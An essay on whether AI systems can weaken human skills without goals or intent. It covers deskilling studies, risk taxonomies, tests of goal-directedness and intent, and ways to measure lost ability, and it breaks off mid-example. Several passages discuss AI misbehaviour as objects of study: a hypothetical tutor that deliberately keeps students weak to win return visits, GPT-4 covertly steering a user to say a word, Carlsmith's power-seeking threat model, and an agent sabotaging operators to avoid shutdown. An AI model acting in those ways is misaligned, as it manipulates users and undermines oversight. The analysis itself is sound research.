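# Whether AI needs goals or intent to weaken human abilities

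## The claim and what would make it true or false

AI systems now write, calculate, read medical images, give advice and keep people company. Researchers in education, medicine and AI safety (the study of how to prevent harm from AI) have begun to ask how this affects human abilities. Much of the writing on AI risk concerns systems that pursue the wrong goals or people who misuse AI. A different claim is that an AI system can take over what people do, or leave them less able to do it, without having goals or intending the result. In 2023, Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, an essay that first appeared in The Conversation, argued that people who leave their judgments to algorithms will get worse at judging, even without a machine takeover. The essay also dismissed AI systems that plan towards goals as science fiction. AI agents now do this, but the argument about judgment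 doesn't depend on whether such systems exist.

Suppose a secondary-school student has an AI assistant that answers every homework question correctly as soon as she asks. The assistant does not flatter her or hide anything, and it stops when she closes the window. Researchers would call it intent-aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its user or developer wants. When she later takes an exam without it, she cannot solve the kind of problem the homework was meant to teach her to solve.

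The assistant could have harmed her by giving her finished answers on request, because homework is practice and those answers removed the need to practise. The answers contained no errors, so better accuracy would not have helped. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), a research agenda for data visualization, lists "solving problem sets without attempting a solution" among the clearly skill-damaging uses of AI, along with replacing reading with summaries. The same assistant might do no harm to a classmate who tries each problem first and then checks her answer, or to a teacher who mastered the material years ago. The harm depends on both what the system can do and how a person uses it.

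### The exact claim

The claim is that an AI system can weaken or displace a human ability without intending the loss or having a goal that the loss serves. This leaves open whether AI systems have goals. The claim could be true even if they have very dangerous ones, and even if most uses of AI leave people as able as before or more able.

The opposite view would have to be that in every case where people have lost an ability because of an AI system, the system had some goal that the loss served. One sound counterexample would refute it. The student's case is sound if the assistant had no goal that her failure served, if she is less able than she would have been without the assistant, and if using it caused the difference. If any of these conditions is false, her case does not refute the view, though another case might.

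The universal statement requires the loss of ability to serve a goal, so it is not enough for a goal to exist somewhere in the system. A critic could defend the statement by counting approval as the goal. Developers train assistants to produce answers that people approve of, so perhaps the assistant pursues approval and the student's dependence helps it get that approval. But the assistant would have given her the same answers if she had somehow learned the algebra anyway, so her failure to learn it did not cause the assistant's behaviour.

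It is easy to establish that AI can weaken human abilities without having goals or intent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recalls what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills fade, so the operator is least ready to step in when it matters most. Nobody thought the control systems of 1983 had goals of their own. How often AI use has this effect and how much people lose by it remain in dispute, and a thought experiment cannot settle either question. Communications of the ACM reports that doctors' detection rate for precancerous lesions fell from 28.4% to 22.4% when they worked without AI after a period of working with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the drop as 6%, but it is six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original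 rate. A before-and-after comparison leaves room for other causes, and one clinical study is little evidence of how common such losses are.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) makes the boldest version of the claim. Krook imagines an artificial general intelligence that acts in humanity's best interests. People still lose their skills, because once the system decides better than they do, they have little reason to keep deciding for themselves. He compares the outcome to a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone who cannot. This system does have goals, and they are good, so the scenario concerns whether good goals would protect people. Krook concludes that they would not, but he relies on strong assumptions: that AI will surpass humans at a wide range of tasks, that people will keep handing over decisions as it does, and that institutions will come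 to resist human decision-making. His analogy also blurs the loss of authority with the loss of ability, since a person under a guardian has lost the authority to decide, but whether he has also lost the ability depends on whether he still gets any practice.

### Challenging people and weakening them

An AI system challenges people when it does a task as well as they do, or better, and takes over the task or the role. This is displacement, and it can leave people's abilities unchanged. A translator who loses her last client to a translation system can still translate as well as she could a year earlier. The student, by contrast, still has her place in the class but cannot do the algebra.

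*Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists human cognitive degradation and human function displacement as separate risks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise covers declining skills and effects on jobs in separate sections. Displacement can lead to degradation, since the translator's fluency will probably fade from disuse if she finds no other work in her trade. But evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A test on which a model beats professionals, or a fall in the hiring of junior writers, doesn't show whether anyone can do less than before.

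Telling whether someone has become weaker requires separating unaided ability, which is what a person can do without the AI, from assisted performance, which is what they produce with it. The student's assisted performance was perfect all autumn. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that measures of what a human and an AI produce together cannot detect the slower change in what the human is learning. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) similarly warns that developers who optimise for immediate convenience or productivity miss the gradual effect on skill and agency.

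Unaided ability can fall short in two ways. Deskilling is the decline of an ability that a person already had, as with the doctors. Failure to form a skill means that a learner does not gain an ability with the AI that she would have gained without it. Suppose the student would have scored 40 out of 100 on an unaided test in September. By December she would have reached 70 if she had done her own homework, but with the assistant she reaches only 45. Her score has risen by 5 points, but it is 25 points lower than it would have been without the assistant. Comparing only her September and December scores would miss this shortfall. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* raises the same worry about users of AI agents, who may never build the foundations they need to become experts.

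Both losses often begin with cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to an outside aid. This habit is not yet a loss. People have long offloaded arithmetic and telephone numbers, and they may put the effort they save into something more useful.

Goal and intent also need working definitions, which formal tests can refine. A system has a goal when it organises its behaviour to bring about some outcome, and takes another route if one closes. Intent means choosing an action because of an outcome it brings about, whether that outcome is an end or a means. By this definition, a side effect is not intended, even if the chooser foresaw it. Lawyers are stricter, and a commenter on the forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists their categories, from intent through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness and negligence down to accident. These categories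 help in judging the people around a system. A company that knows its homework assistant stops children from learning, and sells it unchanged, may be at fault even though neither the company nor the assistant has that result as a goal.

Capability-driven harm is harm that results from what an AI system can do and how people use it, without serving any goal of the system's own. Agentic misalignment is harm that an AI system causes by pursuing a goal its developers or users did not want it to, or by using means they did not allow.

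### Why AI safety came to centre on goals

Work on AI safety has focused mostly on misalignment. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes aligning systems with human goals as a leading approach in the main AI companies and in academic research. It also warns that an aligned system would be a powerful tool for a malicious user, but this danger still depends on someone having bad goals.

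*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report from the foundation Open Philanthropy, gives the clearest reasons for this focus. It is concerned with systems that have three properties. They have advanced capability, which means they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They plan agentically, which means they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. They also have strategic awareness, which means their model represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system has a reason to seek power whatever its objectives are, because power helps with nearly all objectives. If its objectives are faulty, people then face an opponent. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which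 is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in 2022.

The claim about human abilities does not require agentic planning or strategic awareness. It still requires capability, but at a much lower threshold. The homework assistant only has to be good enough, and easy enough to reach, that a student would rather ask than try, which is far short of surpassing the best mathematicians. The assistant may well do some planning, since Carlsmith allows that a system that only answers questions can count as an agent. The example still supports the claim as long as the assistant does not plan for the student to fail.

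Carlsmith also gives a reason to expect that harm from AI systems that do not seek power will stay limited. He grants that such systems may do a great deal of damage, but they will not resist when people try to stop them, so it is hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale. This argument concerns how serious the harm can get and does not challenge the claim that it is possible. Its weak point is the assumption that people would notice the problem, because assisted performance stays high while unaided ability falls. If Bainbridge was right, the people who would have to correct the problem are also among those losing their skills. Carlsmith does seem right about resistance, since a school that removes an AI assistant may face opposition from students and parents but not from the software.

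### Misuse, accident and structure

An older scheme sorts AI risks by what went wrong at the last step into misuse, where a person uses the system unethically, and accidents, where the system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this scheme leaves out harms that arise because a technology changes the situation in which people act. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent but contested reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise rapidly and fully or not at all, which helped to bring on the war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. They called such causes structural, and they listed the displacement of labour among the possible structural effects of AI. They test for a structural cause by asking whether the level of risk would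 have stayed about the same if one agent had behaved differently.

The student's case doesn't fit neatly into misuse, accident or structural risk. She is not malicious and the assistant works as designed, which rules out misuse and, on a strict reading, accident. But the harm is not plainly structural either, since she could have prevented it by trying the problems first, or the developer could have by making the assistant give hints. The cause becomes structural in a school that grades finished homework and where most students use an assistant. A student who abstains there gets lower marks, and her restraint doesn't help the others learn. This fits the view in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structure is a perspective on any risk, not a category that only some risks belong to.

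Google DeepMind's more recent scheme leaves a similar gap. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, partly according to which actor, if any, has bad intent. Misalignment, as the paper defines it, requires the system to knowingly cause harm against its developer's intent. A mistake is a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm the system did not foresee, whereas the student's loss builds up over months of correct answers. The paper acknowledges that its categories are not exhaustive, and it leaves structural risks out of scope because they often call for new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply. Harm to human abilities can therefore fall outside a large laboratory's technical programme even if no one there has judged it unimportant.

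Other surveys of risk treat the weakening of human abilities as a separate category. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes a category for the loss of human agency and autonomy, which covers people "becoming cognitively enfeebled" as they delegate key decisions. One expert in the study described people handing so many decisions to two companies' tools that they could no longer think critically, while the companies' owners gained influence. This example does not depend on the tools having goals or intent. There is a further dispute over whether such losses could add up to gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step.

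### Questions for judging a case

Anyone who has to judge a particular case needs to answer four questions, and the order matters because each answer narrows the next.

1. Did the system have a relevant goal? A goal is relevant only if the loss served it. It helps to ask whether the system would have acted differently had the person kept or gained the ability anyway. A company's wish for more usage belongs to the company, unless training has built the pursuit of usage into the system's own behaviour.

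2. Did anyone lose an ability? The measure is unaided ability, set against what the person could have done by then without the AI. If a machine has taken over a job and the worker's skill is intact, the case is one of displacement, which may be serious for other reasons.

3. What caused the loss? People who use AI heavily may differ from other people to begin with. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Gerlich's finding that frequent users of AI tools score lower on critical thinking, and cautions that nobody has yet established that conversational AI causes sustained offloading. Where the AI did play a part, it remains to find out which part: the design of the system, the way the person used it, or the pressures on both.

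4. What would prevent it? Correcting a system's goals will not help if no goal produced the loss. For the student, the remedy might be an assistant that withholds the full answer until she has made an attempt, or a school that gives its marks for work done without one.

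## How to decide whether an AI system has a goal or an intent

Researchers have not agreed on a standard for judging whether a system organises its behaviour around an outcome. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) treats the formal definition of intention as an open problem, and cites Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook on multi-agent systems, which called the attempt "the road to hell". A judge could ask whether describing the system as having goals predicts what it does, whether it has the mental states of someone who wants something, or whether a particular outcome was among the reasons for a particular choice. A judge can reach different verdicts on the same homework assistant depending on which standard they use.

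### Does talk of goals predict the behaviour?

The philosopher Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways an opponent could predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the opponent would trace the machine's electrical states by the laws of physics. From the design stance, he would follow its program and assume that nothing breaks. Neither is practical against a strong machine, so he does better to take the intentional stance and ask what move would be best for a player who knows the position and wants to win. In 1971 Dennett claimed only that ascribing desires to the computer worked, not that it really had them. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, went further and argued that if this strategy reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, the system is a believer in the fullest sense. He held that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but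 that how well it works is an objective fact.

This standard needs no access to a system's internals, and it applies to people, animals and machines alike. The worry is that it applies to everything. Dennett considered a lectern, which one could say stays put because it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world. He replied that this description predicts nothing we did not already know. Thermostats are harder, because they do respond to their surroundings. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a stricter condition, that the goal must unify behaviours that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways, set off by different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. One mechanism explains everything a simple thermostat does, so a goal adds little to the explanation. A homework assistant that solves equations, corrects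 commas and summarises novels is more like the animal, and "it tries to give the user what she asked for" is a fair summary of what it does.

It is hard to say exactly which goal a system has. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a formal descendant of Dennett's idea, due to MacDermott and colleagues, which rates a decision as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict it by assuming the system is optimising some utility function. A mouse that wanders at random through a maze gets the lowest rating for wanting cheese, and a mouse that always takes the uniquely best route gets the highest. But the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and in a simple maze all three goals predict the same route. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, only how well a model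 fits a system. For the homework assistant, "approval" and "a customer who keeps coming back" may predict the same answers on most days, yet the student's loss of skill could serve only the second goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the observer sees everything and can design the test environments, and if the agent maximises utility optimally and generalises perfectly, conditions that no commercial chatbot comes close to meeting.

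### Does the system have a mind?

Many people would say that nothing can intend an outcome unless it has beliefs and desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) divide this requirement into internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. They find good evidence for representations. In one experiment they discuss, Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and a separate classifier could then read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. They leave open whether chatbots have robust dispositions to act, because it is unclear whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them.

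Other accounts require less. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of theories of belief and desire imply that language agents can have both. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out that interpretationists, who side with Dennett, don't think having beliefs and desires requires consciousness or any particular inner state.

Looking inside the system may not settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. These networks were very simple, and the Othello result shows that internal activity can be easier to interpret than weights. Still, the experiment shows that a network can learn a task that such a classifier can't identify from its weights.

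Whether an AI system has mental states matters for blame, and for whether the system can itself be wronged. But requiring mental states is a poor standard for testing the claim that AI can weaken human abilities without goals or intent, because it could make the claim true by default. If no AI system has a mind, then no AI system has ever harmed anyone intentionally, and an agent that sabotages its operators to avoid being switched off falls into the same class as an over-helpful tutor. Anyone judging these systems needs to tell those two apart, whether or not machines have minds. Chalmers's terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", from *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, are enough for this purpose.

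### Was the outcome a reason for the choice?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define an agent as intending to cause an outcome with its action if a different action would be just as good for it, once that different action was guaranteed to cause the outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not bother, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. But if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he does intend to collect the money.

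Ward and colleagues make this exact with a structural causal influence model, which consists of a diagram, a set of functions and a probability distribution. The diagram contains decisions (D), utilities (U), which the agent tries to maximise, and chance variables, which are everything else. Arrows show which variables influence which, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it chooses. The functions calculate the value of each variable except the decision from the variables that point to it. The probability distribution covers background factors outside the agent's control, and a setting gives each of these factors a value. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing D. The policy and the setting together determine the value of every variable.

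An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes a set of outcomes O in a given setting if three conditions hold:

1. O is part of a set of outcomes Y (possibly O itself), and each variable in Y has a set of settings W in which its outcome counts as part of the agent's reason. The given setting belongs to W for every outcome in O.
2. There is some other policy π′ that the agent could have followed, such that

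   expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when, in the settings W, Y takes the values it would have had under π.

3. No smaller choice of Y or W satisfies the inequality.

The left side of the inequality is what the agent expects from its actual policy, π, and the right side is what it would expect from doing something else if the outcomes in Y would happen anyway. If the right side is at least as large, getting those outcomes explains why the agent preferred π. Y can contain several outcomes, which allows for mixed motives. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and no one of these reasons would be enough on its own. She intends all three outcomes, but she does not intend the newsletter she also receives, because the inequality holds without it and the third condition removes it. The settings exclude outcomes that happen by luck. A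 recommender system that maximises viewing time intends its user to watch, except on nights when he has fallen asleep with the app running and would have counted as watching whatever it showed him.

The diagram alone can rule out intent. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if some path of arrows runs from the decision through the outcome to the utility. For Bob, an arrow runs from his decision D to the insurance payment I, and another from I to his utility U. An arrow also runs from D to the car, but none leaves the car, so he cannot intend what happens to it. If D cannot influence an outcome, the outcome is the same under the alternative policy, so fixing it changes nothing. If the outcome cannot influence U, fixing it does not change the agent's utility. In both cases the inequality holds without that outcome, so the third condition excludes it.

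Such a path is necessary for intent but not sufficient. The converse theorem shows only that, for any diagram with such a path, the agent intends the outcome under some functions and probabilities. Under others it does not, because an arrow shows that one variable affects another, but not in which direction or by how much.

### A tutor that chooses between answers and hints

Suppose an AI tutor can give each student either the answer or a hint. Its score is the chance that the student approves, which is 0.9 for an answer and 0.6 for a hint. The student's unaided test mark, which isn't part of the score, falls from 50 to 45 after a month of answers and rises from 50 to 60 after a month of hints.

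The tutor gives answers because they score 0.9 and hints score only 0.6. We can test whether it intends the loss of skill by imagining that hints also lowered the mark to 45. Hints would still score 0.6 and the tutor would still give answers, so the loss is a side effect. If hints were instead guaranteed the same approval as answers, they would score 0.9 and be just as good, so the tutor does intend the approval. This matches the diagram, where an arrow runs from the decision to skill but none runs from skill to the score.

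Suppose the developers instead score the tutor on return visits. A student whose mark has fallen to 45 needs more help and comes back with probability 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a student at 60. The tutor still gives answers, and the student's mark still drops to 45. But if hints also lowered her mark to 45, they too would score 0.8, and the tutor would have no reason to prefer answers. It now prefers answers because they lower her mark, so it intends the loss as a means to the visits. The table adds two more ways of scoring the same tutor.

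| What the score counts | Answer | Hint | Hint, if it caused the same loss of skill | Does the tutor intend the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No |
| Return visits | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Approval plus return visits | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 | Yes, together with approval |
| Approval, less 0.1 if skill falls | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | No |

When the score adds approval and return visits, the loss of skill alone does not explain why the tutor chooses answers, which score 1.7. Hints would score only 1.4 if they caused the same loss, and also 1.4 if they won the same approval without lowering skill. They would match the score for answers only if they did both, so the tutor intends both the approval and the loss, as Alice does with her gift. The last row shows that a path from skill to the score is not sufficient for intent. Skill affects the score in that row, but a loss of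 skill lowers it, so the tutor gives answers in spite of the damage.

The same reasoning underlies the rougher question asked earlier, whether the student's assistant would have behaved the same way if she had learned the algebra anyway. In practice the judge has no table of scores, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the test, which guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. They tried this on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user asked about chewing aspirin for a suspected heart attack, the model told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to chew the aspirin. This is evidence that the model gave its first reply to get him to seek help.

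The behavioural test matches the full definition only for a system that acts optimally under every change and departs from its default only for a strict gain. It can also mislead a judge who varies one outcome at a time. If the tutor is scored on approval plus return visits, guaranteeing the loss of skill alone would not change its behaviour, because a score of 1.7 is still higher than 1.4, and the judge would wrongly conclude that the tutor did not intend the loss. Ward and colleagues concede that checking every combination of outcomes is infeasible in practice. Their model also covers only a single decision and treats the user as part of the environment. Rajcic and Søgaard object that real agents respond to one another, and that the calculations quickly become intractable once a model allows for this. A student responds to the tutor in this way when she learns over a term which requests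 get her full answers. Even so, the causal standard suits questions about lost abilities better than the other two, because it can be applied to one outcome without a full account of the system's goals.

### Four places where a goal may sit

People who say that "the AI" wants engagement may be talking about the model, the objective its developers trained it on, the company that sells it, or the person using it. Anyone deciding whether there is a goal or an intent should consider each one separately.

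A model's goal can differ from its training objective. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent that di Langosco and colleagues studied in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level. The agent was trained to collect the coin, but collecting it was not in itself the agent's reason for running to the end.

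A training objective can also favor a behavior because of an effect that the model does not represent. Suppose the tutor scored on return visits has learned that answers bring students back, but has no representation of the students' skill. Ward and colleagues judge intent by the agent's own picture of the world. In their example, Louis sets out to kill his uncle and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be that uncle. Louis did not intend the death he caused, and by the same reasoning the tutor does not intend the loss of skill. But the loss still explains why training led the tutor to give answers, since answers earned more visits than hints only because they left students weaker. A judge who examined only the finished model would miss this, so the judge also needs to examine the training objective.

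The company makes different decisions, such as which score to use and whether to release the tutor. If it chose return visits as the score because weaker students come back more often, it intends the loss of skill, whatever the model represents. If it chose approval without considering skill and later profits from students who depend on the tutor, it benefits from the loss but did not choose the score for that reason. The user usually wants finished homework or a free evening, and getting worse at algebra helps with neither.

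When an AI agent carries out a task over many steps, the user and the model share in setting its goals. In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton observe that human operators still specify most of these systems' goals, as a passenger names a destination to a driverless car, while the system forms the sub-goals. Instructions can also give a system a goal in one conversation that it lacks in the next. Chalmers argues that what people talk to is best understood as an entity tied to a particular conversation's memory, rather than as the abstract model or the hardware. Anyone judging whether the tutor has a goal or an intent should therefore test it as the school runs it, with the operator's instructions in place.

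### How much "no goal" has to mean

Someone who says that an AI system weakened people "without a goal" might mean that it had no goals at all, that it had no goal about human abilities, or that it had no goal that the loss of ability served. A spelling checker might fit the first description. The tutor scored on approval fits only the second and third. The tutor scored on return visits also has no ultimate goal about human abilities, but the loss serves the goal it does have, so the lack of an ultimate goal about human abilities does not establish that the loss was a side effect. A system can also have a goal about human abilities that the loss does not serve. For example, a tutor whose goal is to raise exam marks might drill students so narrowly that they lose the ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

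The distinction matters because of the obvious objection that developers now train AI agents to pursue goals, to plan, and to try another route when one fails. Chai and Railton cite a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99% of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or developing agents. That figure is weak evidence of how many agents are in use, but the objection is partly right. "AI without goals" is a poor description of a system that works through a programming task for hours, and, taken literally, it will apply to a shrinking share of AI.

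The claim that AI can weaken human abilities without aiming to can still be true if an AI system has goals, as long as the loss doesn't help it achieve any of them. For example, a coding agent may have the goal of making a program pass its tests. A programmer who hands the work over to it may lose practice, but that does not help the program pass.

In one way, this reply makes the claim too easy to establish, because much of the harm from badly misaligned agents would also be a side effect. An agent that diverted a city's electricity to a project nobody wanted might have no use for the resulting blackout. Showing that a loss served no goal therefore doesn't show that the system's goals were acceptable. A judge still has to ask whether the system was pursuing something its developers or users did not want.

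A critic might still call the tutor scored on approval misaligned, because its score left out something that matters. The tutor gives answers because of its goal, and a different goal would have changed the result. If the developers added 0.4 to the score whenever skill rose, hints would earn 1.0 and answers 0.9, so the tutor would switch to hints. This use of "misaligned" is reasonable but broad. It covers any product whose design neglects a harmful side effect, including the automated control systems that Bainbridge wrote about in 1983. A critic who uses the word this way also gives up the view that the loss of skill must serve one of the system's goals.

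The claim still has content because it can be false of a particular system. It is false of the tutor scored on return visits if that tutor represents students' skill and uses a decline in that skill to bring them back. A judge could find out whether it does. The general claim that such losses are possible is modest, though.

### Reading too much into harm or politeness

Inferring intent from harm is a common mistake. The tutor scored on approval and the tutor scored on return visits give the same answers, and the student's mark drops from 50 to 45 with either, so a judge could not work out which tutor she had by measuring her loss, however precisely. Ward and colleagues make a similar point with a robot surgeon that operates on a patient who has no chance of surviving without surgery and a low chance with it. The operation causes the patient's death, but the robot was trying to save him.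 A company's profit from the harm doesn't prove intent either, though it is a good reason to find out how the company chose the score.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from what a system says that it has no harmful intent. Both tutors could tell the student that they want her to learn, and if students like hearing this, a score based on approval will encourage it. In another demonstration, Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", told it that he would have to say "monkey" first, and asked it to write out its reasoning. When the user asked for breakfast ideas, the model suggested cereal with fresh fruit and asked him to guess which fruit monkeys are fond of. The message reads like friendly advice, but the written reasoning states the plan to get him to say "monkey".

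Asking the system a slightly different question is better than trusting its tone, but this can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked, but refused when he added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that the model had intended to teach him to make explosives, since it stopped once he claimed to know. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. A judge who tells the tutor "I already know algebra" runs the same risk, because the sentence changes more than the one fact intended. It is safer to vary the wording over many trials and, where the developer allows it, to retrain the tutor with a score that no longer counts return visits and see whether it starts giving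 hints.

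## How to measure whether a person has lost an ability

Psychologists who study learning distinguish performance, how well someone does during practice, from learning, the change that lasts and carries over to new conditions. Either can improve without the other. A student may hand in a page of correct answers and remember none of it, or get most of an exercise wrong and do well the following week. An AI assistant can very easily improve a student's performance without improving their learning, because it can do the work itself. Only a test without the assistant can show what the student learned, and what the result means depends on how the test is designed.

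### The procedure and the reason for each step

1. Measure what each person can do unaided, before anyone uses the AI.
2. Assign people at random to work with the AI or without it.
3. Take the AI away.
4. Test everyone on problems they have not seen before.
5. Test everyone again after a delay, on further new problems.

Without a baseline test, a researcher who finds a low score at the end can't tell whether the person lost the skill or never had it. The baseline also lets the researcher exclude people who lack the basics before the AI can affect their scores.

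Random assignment addresses the bias that arises when people choose whether to use AI. If struggling students use it more, a simple comparison of users with non-users will make their existing struggles look like an effect of the AI. If keen students use it more, the same comparison may hide a real loss.

The result also depends on what the people without AI do in the meantime. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) sets out a protocol for testing tools that help people judge whether claims are true. It recommends two comparison groups, one that practises the same task without AI and one that spends the time on something unrelated. Suppose people later score 65% after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no practice. Practising with AI helped less than practising without it, but more than not practising, so the five-point shortfall is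 a missed gain and need not be a decline.

A person has to be tested without the AI, because otherwise the test measures assisted performance. Trattner calls the immediate drop in performance when the AI is removed the tool-removal cost and warns that, despite the name, it measures only what the tool is adding at the time. The drop does not show a loss of skill, just as reading less well without glasses does not show that the glasses weakened someone's eyes. Measuring a loss of skill requires comparing the person's unaided score with the unaided score of someone who practised differently.

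The final test needs new problems because people can remember particular answers without being able to work out others. The new problems must also be about as hard as those in the baseline test, or a change in score may reflect a difference in difficulty rather than a change in ability. Where possible, researchers can vary the order of the two sets, so that some participants start with the problems that others get at the end.

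A delay before testing separates a lasting change from a passing one. Just after the AI is removed, people may be annoyed or thrown by the change, while those who practised alone have the method fresh in mind. Trattner suggests waiting 7 to 14 days, but notes that even this does not establish effects that last for months. Some people also don't come back for the later test. If those who struggled most without the AI stay away, the AI group will look better than it is.

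A study that finds no statistically significant difference has not shown that the AI did no harm. To show that, researchers have to decide in advance what loss would be too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Many researchers don't do this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites a review of 56 studies, only 21% of which had the minimum statistical power.

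### Why output can rise while ability suffers

Fan gives the quantities in such a study separate names. Z is the assigned condition, meaning how the system is set up to help. The system might give full answers, give hints, comment on the person's attempt or only judge it. A is how the mental work is actually divided: who plans, who produces the answer, who checks it and who corrects it. Y is the immediate output, such as the finished homework. K0 is unaided ability at the start, and K1 is unaided ability after a period of use, including what the person retains over time and can transfer to new problems. The change in ability is ΔK = K1 − K0.

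The student's marks from the first example fit this scheme, if we suppose that her own homework would have earned 65.

| | Homework (Y) | Unaided in September (K0) | Unaided in December (K1) | Change (ΔK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 100 | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| Without it | 65 | 40 | 70 | +30 |

The assistant raised Y by 35 points and lowered ΔK by 25. Her ΔK is still positive, whereas deskilling would make it negative.

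There is reason to expect the quality of people's work with AI and their ability to work without it to move in opposite directions. Research on "desirable difficulties" has found that people often learn more durably when practice makes them recall things, notice mistakes and correct them, even though this makes the practice slower and less accurate. An assistant that does these things for them improves the output by removing the part of the task that teaches. But a good explanation can improve both a student's homework and the student's own ability, and Fan reviews trials in which unaided ability rose after people had used AI.

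The kind of help a system offers is easy to confuse with how much the person thinks. One student can ask for hints until nothing remains to work out, and another can take a full answer and check every line. Researchers can randomise the kind of help, but they can't easily randomise how much a person thinks. Fan found three trials that randomised the kind of help and none that randomised how much people thought. The evidence that an assistant's design affects learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does so by changing how much of the mental work the person does, though that explanation is plausible.

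### What usage logs leave out

AI companies hold records of millions of conversations, but these records don't show whether a person has lost a skill. The Anthropic Economic Index, which draws on more than four million conversations with an AI assistant, classes about 57% of use as augmentation, where a person works along with the AI, and 43% as automation. These labels are a rough guide to A, and the logs also contain Y, but they contain neither K0 nor K1. If a mathematician and a first-year student ask for the same proof, their logs may be identical, although only the student has missed practice she needed. Collecting more conversations would not help, because they would also lack K0 and K1.

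The logs also over-represent people who already have their skills. Fan compared AI use across 670 American occupations and found average exposure of 12–13% in those that require at least a bachelor's degree, against less than 1% in those that require little preparation. These averages can't show for certain whether an individual user already has a skill, since an experienced programmer may be a beginner with an unfamiliar library.

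Adding grades to the logs helps but is not enough. Fan examined the records of 181 university students and found that they scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so she could not attribute the gap to AI. She proposes linking students' conversations, with their consent, to immediate and delayed unaided tests on the same topics. She expects such a study to need thousands of students because effects in everyday use are probably smaller than those in trials.

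Logs are more useful where a platform has tests built in. After ChatGPT appeared, students on one adaptive-learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their unsupervised scores rose, while their scores on supervised tests of retention fell. One would expect this pattern if Y rose at the expense of K1, but nobody assigned these students to use AI, and other things may also have changed.

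### A worked example with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants recruited online in the United States. The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-5. The first experiment had no baseline test, and the second shows how much that mattered.

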